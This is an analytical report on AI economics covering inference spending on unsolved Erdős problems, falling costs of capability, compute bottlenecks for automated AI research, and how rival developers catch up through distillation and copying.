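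Reasoning models have improved faster than other models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the longer answers.

### What larger budgets bought in 2026

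The best recent evidence comes from unsolved mathematics problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open problems that Paul Erdős had posed or made popular. Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

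A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with more money, and it eventually solved five:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
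| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", which is true, but the returns fell steeply. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. Part of that money went on solving the same problems again, and the extra attempts weren't systematic, so this is only a rough guide. Astra had also solved problem 1 during the official run, but that solution didn't count because it went over the $300 limit. (Adamczewski and Bloom had metered Astra at an older model's prices, so its unsuccessful attempts actually ran to about $550.)

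Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one solution would have been 97%. Astra may be able to solve some of these problems at a much higher price, but a few more tries at the same price would probably fail too.

The weaker models' results give less reason to think that more compute can replace a better model. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, at average costs of $159 and $211 respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at both with $300, which buys about twice as many tokens from Sol as from Astra. This isn't conclusive, because Sol had only one attempt at each problem and wasn't tested with $3,000 or $30,000.

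Some of the failures may have more to do with Lean than with mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean. A model could therefore find the right argument but exhaust its budget before it finished formalising the proof, in which case a larger budget might help a lot.

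Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 problems, of which people and AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. We can't tell from the total alone whether the results were due to a better model or a bigger budget.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has tested larger sums on a different kind of problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an entry that was already very fast. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

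METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human work. The best agent was more cost-effective than people only up to about $3,300 of spending, and the worst never was. A newer model or a person could have matched GPT-5's $10,000 result for less. METR didn't test the newest models, which might do better.

### Cheaper answers and dearer records

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of getting the best available score rose by a factor of 3 to 18, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens that models used by the lowest price at which anyone sold those tokens.

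At those rates, if a record-breaking answer costs $100 this year, an equally good answer will cost $10 to $20 next year, and a record-breaking answer next year will cost $300 to $1,800. Some record-breaking answers cost far more. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

They also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running the test had stayed the same. The best scores actually rose about twice as fast as that on the GPQA Diamond science questions, but only 14% faster on AIME mathematics and 12% faster on a test of fixing software bugs.

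This seems to contradict Ord, who attributes 92% of the gain on AIME questions to longer reasoning. But Ord compared one reasoning model with its predecessor, while Gundlach and colleagues followed prices for a year and a half, long enough for cheap models to catch up. On AIME, a $0.10 budget bought about the same score as a $1 budget had three months earlier. Both findings can be true if users first pay for a lot of inference to get an ability, and developers then find ways to provide it with much less inference.

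Epoch AI's reply to Ord says developers lower the cost of a given capability by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and running them on better software and chips. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI adds that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, and that there may be a limit to how small a capable model can be.

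*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives less reason to count on falling prices. It finds that the list price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the old ones, and the paper's price index didn't fall over the first seven months of 2026. The price per token should fall more slowly than the cost of a finished task, because it doesn't include savings from models that need fewer tokens, but 40% a year is still much less than a fivefold drop.

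Zhu also tried to measure the price of finished tasks, but withdrew an early result and now says the data don't establish that it fell. The token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year, so Zhu's results can't refute that estimate. Last year's abilities are probably still getting cheaper, but a deployer would be unwise to plan on a tenfold saving every year.

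### When money can replace a better model

Buyers with large budgets can usually pay for the strongest model too, so they have little reason to use a weaker one. Using more compute in place of a better model matters most to deployers and compute owners that can't get the best model, or that want to be able to refuse its developer's price.

Running a weaker model many times is likely to work well if a computer can check the work and the model sometimes gets it right. In the tests of data agents, one run of GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task on average, while one run of GLM, a Chinese model, cost 5.5 cents. A user could run GLM about 150 times for the price of running Astra once. If GLM had a 3% chance of success on each attempt, 150 independent attempts would give it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If it had a 0.1% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success would be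 only 14%. The user would also have to pay for the checking, which could easily cost more than 5.5 cents an attempt if a person did it.

A software company with good automatic tests could therefore do much of its routine bug-fixing with a cheap model and plenty of compute. A law firm would find this harder, because a lawyer would have to read every draft, and the lawyer's time would soon cost more than the cheap model saved. A poorer competitor that could afford one answer from a stronger model might well do better. The stronger model might also be the only one that could solve the hardest problems, as Astra was on the two Erdős problems it solved every time.

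## Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

A developer can charge a premium only while its model is better than its competitors', and building the next model takes chips as well as ideas. Automated research therefore ends a developer's dependence on compute owners only if AI systems that do research can make up for a shortage of chips.

### What an automated laboratory needs chips for

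Automated AI researchers need chips for inference and more chips to test their ideas. Suppose one thinks of a new way to filter training data. It can write the code in minutes, but to test the filter, it has to train one model with the filter and another without it. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the developer will probably want to repeat the test on larger models before using the filter in a full training run.

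Developers already spend much more on research than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that, or 10%, on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, AI-written training data and other research. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

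These figures measure dollars, and experiments get fewer calculations per dollar than final runs do because chips sit idle while people fix bugs or wait for the next test. Even if OpenAI's other work used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, it would still account for about 80% of the calculations.

Much less is known about the cost of running the AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found almost no data on it. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The figure doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research compute now goes to AI researchers.

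### How a shortage of experiments limits research

Economists often describe this kind of problem with a *CES production function*, a formula in which one number, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labour, whether human or AI, and *K* be experiment compute. If both equal 1 today and count equally, the pace of research is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

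where ρ is 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

Suppose AI increases research labour a thousandfold while experiment compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, research works like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take half as long as before, so research can go at most twice as fast. If σ is 2, more thinking can replace most of the experiments, and research goes 266 times as fast.

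| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of research with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour | Fall in pace if the developer with 1,000 times the labour loses half its experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times | 48% |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times | 43% |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit | 29% |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit | 2% |

The last column roughly measures a compute owner's leverage. If the owner took back half of the experiment chips, the pace of research would halve at an elasticity of 0.5, no matter how many AI researchers the developer had, but would barely fall at an elasticity of 2.

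The formula also assumes that labour and compute are in balance today. A commenter on a forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrated the problem with a hypothetical slow researcher, Bob, who has all of today's chips to himself. With an elasticity of about 0.7, the formula implies that no number of brilliant colleagues could make Bob's laboratory more than a few times as fast. But real developers with the same chips are much more than a few times as fast as Bob would be. If today's developers are also short of researchers relative to chips, the limits in the table are too low.

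### What developers' past spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. The companies responded by using far more of it per employee, as they should if compute can easily replace researchers. The estimate of 2.58 means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.

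But the models were growing too. As a made-up example, if compute became 10 times cheaper while the largest models came to need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at 1% of full size would cost 10 times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as if they couldn't replace them with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

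The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but the results could be wrong if it changed over time. This is especially a problem for the second estimate, because a constant fraction means every company could run the same number of large experiments every year. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that other research used about nine times as much compute as final training runs, measured in dollars, instead of a third as much. Cheryl Wu worked on both papers, so the gap may come from different definitions, but it shows how little outsiders know about these companies' research compute.

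The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while 2.58 is above it. By the formula above, a thousandfold rise in labour would make research about 330 times as fast if the true value is 2.58, but only about 16 times as fast if it is 0.89.

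Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, progress on fixed chips can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, research has no maximum speed, but progress accelerates only if *r* is above a threshold that is higher than the usual 1. With equal weights for labour and compute, that threshold is 2.

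Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have estimated that compute is about two thirds of the cost of AI research, which would raise the threshold for *r* to 3. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of *r* is only 1.2, but it already includes a smaller deduction for fixed experiment compute. Comparing it with a threshold of 3 would therefore count some of the compute shortage twice.

### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

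The fullest reply to the bottleneck argument is Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). It predates Whitfill and Wu's paper and responds to Epoch AI, which used the elasticity of 0.7 from American factories. That elasticity would limit research to about five times its present pace, but Davidson finds any limit below 10 times implausible. Better researchers could design smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and make code more efficient, and he doubts that a washing machine factory could save nearly as much in similar ways. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1.

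Davidson also argues that factory data show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them more intelligent. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that research would go six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. The factory data also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, and Davidson calls using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold change "heroic". The same objection applies to his own range, which is based mostly on his judgement about what AI researchers could do.

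Davidson's best argument is that better software lets each experiment use less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that these grow along with the models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen a great deal over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.5 or 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew and could have partly made up for the drop in large experiments.

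Other research suggests that large experiments are hard to avoid. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, asked whether better algorithms alone could produce very rapid progress, and reported that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips might therefore find better algorithms but be unable to get the full benefit from them.

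But past developers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs, because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a developer that expected no more chips might look for such algorithms, as university laboratories already do.

According to Forethought, Davidson sees a 10% to 40% chance that AI training could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year without more hardware. Even he thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress after the first few tenfold improvements.

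Ho and Whitfill think that experiments would now do more to settle the disagreement than further modelling. For example, a developer could randomly give its researchers different amounts of compute and see how much they discover, or test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could afford the large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

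Small changes in research labour wouldn't reveal much about the elasticity, though. By the formula, doubling the labour makes research 33% faster at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% faster at 1 and 46% faster at 2, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase would make research 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times as fast at the same elasticities, and those differences would be much easier to distinguish.

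### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, avoid having to know the elasticity by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up research now. They multiply three numbers:

- The return to research, which is *r* estimated in a different way. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
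- The rise in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- The rise in the index when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is more than 1. With the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second must be at least 0.15, which means each extra point of capability must raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, one doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, just enough to double research effort and so double efficiency again. If each point adds less than 15%, each round of improvement produces too little research to keep up the pace.

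Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at about 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

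The 9% is probably too high as an average, because staff may have overestimated how much AI helped them and faster staff still have to wait for experiments. The fourfold figure also refers to Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more than earlier ones, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

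The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and nothing else in the calculation changes, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the estimate of 9% is above it. But the rapid growth in OpenAI's coding inference suggests that research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

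Even a loop that passed the threshold might stay above it only for a while. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI becomes extremely good at improving one of them. Once that step uses almost no compute, training as a whole is only twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI's progress could accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without AI getting much better at most of the work customers pay for.

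Revenue creates another feedback loop. A better model earns more money, which the developer can spend on more chips for training and experiments. Progress could therefore accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to accelerate it alone, but the developer would have to pay much of its new revenue to compute owners.

A different model, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives roughly even odds of self-sustaining acceleration. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI does per chip. In earlier models, enough weak researchers can match one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

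In Tadepalli's model, progress becomes self-sustaining only if AI improves fast enough in both capability and efficiency. If AI needs less compute to run but can't do any new tasks, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it learns new tasks but doesn't need less compute to run, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. In effect, capability and efficiency each have their own *r*, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations.

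Whether AI research can speed up without more chips depends mainly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that test their ideas, so any shortage of experiments would make the 49% estimate too high.

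### What developers have measured

Most of the evidence on how much AI research is already automated comes from developers, who may benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this increase almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity.

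The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff in March 2026, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if the estimate were exact, research as a whole wouldn't be four times as fast. By the formula above, a fourfold rise in labour with no extra experiments makes research 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 2.3 times as fast at 2. These results are so close together that it's impossible to tell from today's productivity figures whether a severe bottleneck lies ahead.

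Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In METR's similar test, described above, the best agent made training only about 1.5% faster.

METR's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they appear to, because METR's agents started from a contest entry that was already very fast and had few easy improvements left. A developer's own training code is probably closer to the contest entry than to Anthropic's test, since its engineers have strong reasons to make it efficient. Cunningham and colleagues infer from METR's result that spending more on automated researchers currently adds little to progress, because the agents ran out of useful ideas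 after spending a few thousand dollars.

Research also involves choosing what to try next. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments from real work when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. The comparison favours the AI because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. A test on moments when the researcher had chosen well would be more informative.

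Evidence from outside the developers suggests smaller gains. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in 2026. METR's study the year before found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Surveys also seem a poor way to measure these gains, because people may not know how long a task would have taken without AI.

A standard list of tasks would at least make developers' claims comparable. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4 ("leads"), AI does most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI made the first ratings itself and calls them quite subjective.

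A count of automated tasks wouldn't show how fast research is going. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go four times as fast. If the remaining quarter included waiting for experiments, hiring more people wouldn't help much, and the developer would need more chips to speed research up further.

### How far software can replace missing chips

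If a compute owner took back half of a developer's chips, the developer would have half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. In the CES formula, that halves the pace of research at any elasticity. Suppose the developer then found a way to run twice as many AI researchers on each remaining chip. It would have as many researchers as before but still only half the experiments, as in the last column of the table. At an elasticity of 2, research would return to 98% of its old pace, so the developer could refuse a large rent increase and lose little research speed. At an elasticity of 0.5, research would stay at 50% of its old pace, and better software for running AI researchers would give the developer almost no bargaining power.

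The developer would do better if the same improvement also halved the compute its experiments need, as Davidson expects. It would then return to its old pace whatever the elasticity. But if the experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models, that reduction could disappear once the developer trained a bigger one.

A low elasticity would also make extra chips much more valuable to developers that have automated their research. With a thousand times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the experiment compute would almost double the pace of research. At an elasticity of 2, the same doubling would raise the pace by less than 3%. If the elasticity were 0.5, such a developer would outbid almost anyone for spare chips, and one that already owned its chips, as Google does, would have a large advantage over those that rent.

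Compute owners would keep a good deal of leverage even if Davidson is right about the elasticity. Within his range of 0.83 to 1, losing half its experiment compute would still slow a developer's research by 29% to 43%, even with a thousand times today's research labour, if the developer couldn't make its experiments use less compute.

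## Whether rivals can catch up with a leading model

Automated research won't give a developer much leverage if rivals can match each new model within a few months, because everyone else will have an alternative. But many of these rivals have far less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined.

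### Catching up with fewer chips

A developer short of chips can try to invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI points out that these approaches narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. If the leader has ten times as much compute and both become twice as efficient, the leader's advantage is still tenfold.

A shortage of chips is a good reason to look for methods that save compute, and DeepSeek has found several. Leading developers may take fewer risks, because an untried method that fails wastes more compute in a bigger training run. But they have the compute to test more ideas, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. They also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic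 against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI thinks that developers with more compute will probably continue to invent faster than those with less.

Rivals can often copy a leading model quickly. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its appearance, a small academic team had built a similar program from little more than an outline of the design. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

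Even a developer that understood a new method on the day it came out would need a few months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. Leaders can also copy their followers, especially when they publish their models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot to produce early training data.

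Distillation probably helps followers most. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones with about 4 billion tokens of training data. The table, from Epoch AI's figures, shows how some of these smaller models scored on two mathematics tests (MATH and the harder AIME) and on the GPQA science questions. "Active parameters" are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
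|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 80% | 72% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94% | 73% | 62% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 93% | 56% | 49% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 84% | 29% | 34% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but does only a little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. A rival can therefore copy one narrow skill very cheaply, but copying everything a model can do is much harder. The rival's model usually also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

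Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute. If the saving is threefold, a tenfold compute gap shrinks to a little over threefold. Epoch AI concludes that the three methods together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap, but says the evidence is limited.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly caught up with GPT-5 in less than six months. It came out in January 2026 and scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took about an eleventh as much training compute, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six months of ordinary progress would cut the compute needed by less than half. The rest of the saving could have come from distillation, skill or training for the benchmarks. But by January OpenAI already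 had GPT-5.2, which scores 154, so K2.5 was still six points behind.

### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Rivals could also use a leading model to do AI research. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of how easily AI developers can replace compute with researchers, has asked why self-improving AI should protect a lead. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9. The rival would have the best model without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

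If each new model costs $10 billion (an invented figure), OpenAI spends $30 billion to get from GPT-6 to GPT-9. A rival that skips GPT-7 and GPT-8 could build a model equivalent to GPT-9 for $10 billion, or spend the whole $30 billion on a better one.

But OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else does. If a new model takes six months to build, and OpenAI tests GPT-8 for three months before selling it, GPT-9 is half finished when the rival starts. The rival also has to pay OpenAI's price for GPT-8's work, while OpenAI pays only for the chips. If OpenAI's earnings from its chips matched Dylan Patel's highest figure for Anthropic, the rival would pay nearly four times what OpenAI pays in chip rent for the same work. The rival also still needs its own chips for experiments and the final training run. Whitfill's argument therefore works best for a rival that already has plenty of chips, such as Google.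 A small rival would save money but might not get ahead.

A leading developer can also refuse to sell access to its model. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports that most leading providers of closed models ban distillation in their terms, and that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China at all. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use, and a rival would then have to steal the weights to copy it.

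### How well the restrictions work

Restrictions haven't stopped rivals from getting access to leading models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If one outside estimate of the length of each exchange is right, MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the number used to distil R1.

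The accusations didn't end the practice. Lawfare describes a later letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators it linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily match, so it isn't surprising that the campaign ran for six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one case of illicit distillation involved its most capable class of models.

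The US government made a much stronger claim in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy. It says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

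Some of the advisory's details are hard to believe. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. Anthropic's accusations also support its long-held case for export controls on chips, because it argues that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips.

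Independent evidence suggests that distillation is common in China but doesn't show how much it contributes to the best models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice. According to the article, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

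Nathan Lambert, who follows open-weight models closely, doesn't think distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. His August 2026 Interconnects article, *GLM-5.3*, discusses a Z.ai model that rivals the best American ones on several coding benchmarks. Z.ai says it achieved this by giving the previous version much more post-training, with more varied tasks and more compute. Lambert argues that a developer can't simply distil the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning or the systems for running them at scale. But developers can buy some of the tasks, and he has heard that American data companies are selling them to Chinese developers.

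Leading developers have technical defences as well as legal ones. The agencies advise them to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, which is especially useful as training data, and VOA reports that the company has disrupted an attempt to extract it. Lambert is puzzled that American developers haven't done more, because researchers have published simple ways of extracting hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A developer can't block those accounts without losing real customers.

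The kind of use Whitfill describes would be even harder to stop. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its own software. A rival doing this might look much like any other software company. It would also need far fewer answers than a distiller, because one good idea or repaired training program can be worth more than a million ordinary exchanges.

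### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest rivals to measure because anyone can test them. Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, they trailed the best models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. From January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points.

Epoch AI got the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't clearly better. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient test, and when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months. The six-month figure fits the 8-point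 gap better, because the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate it takes almost seven months to rise 8 points.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder on the public ones. Lambert thinks release dates also make Chinese developers look closer than they are. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. If an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and Z.ai finishes and releases an equally good one in August, the releases are four months apart, but the models were finished seven months apart.

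The gap in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

On most measurements, followers are further behind in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But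 GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen.

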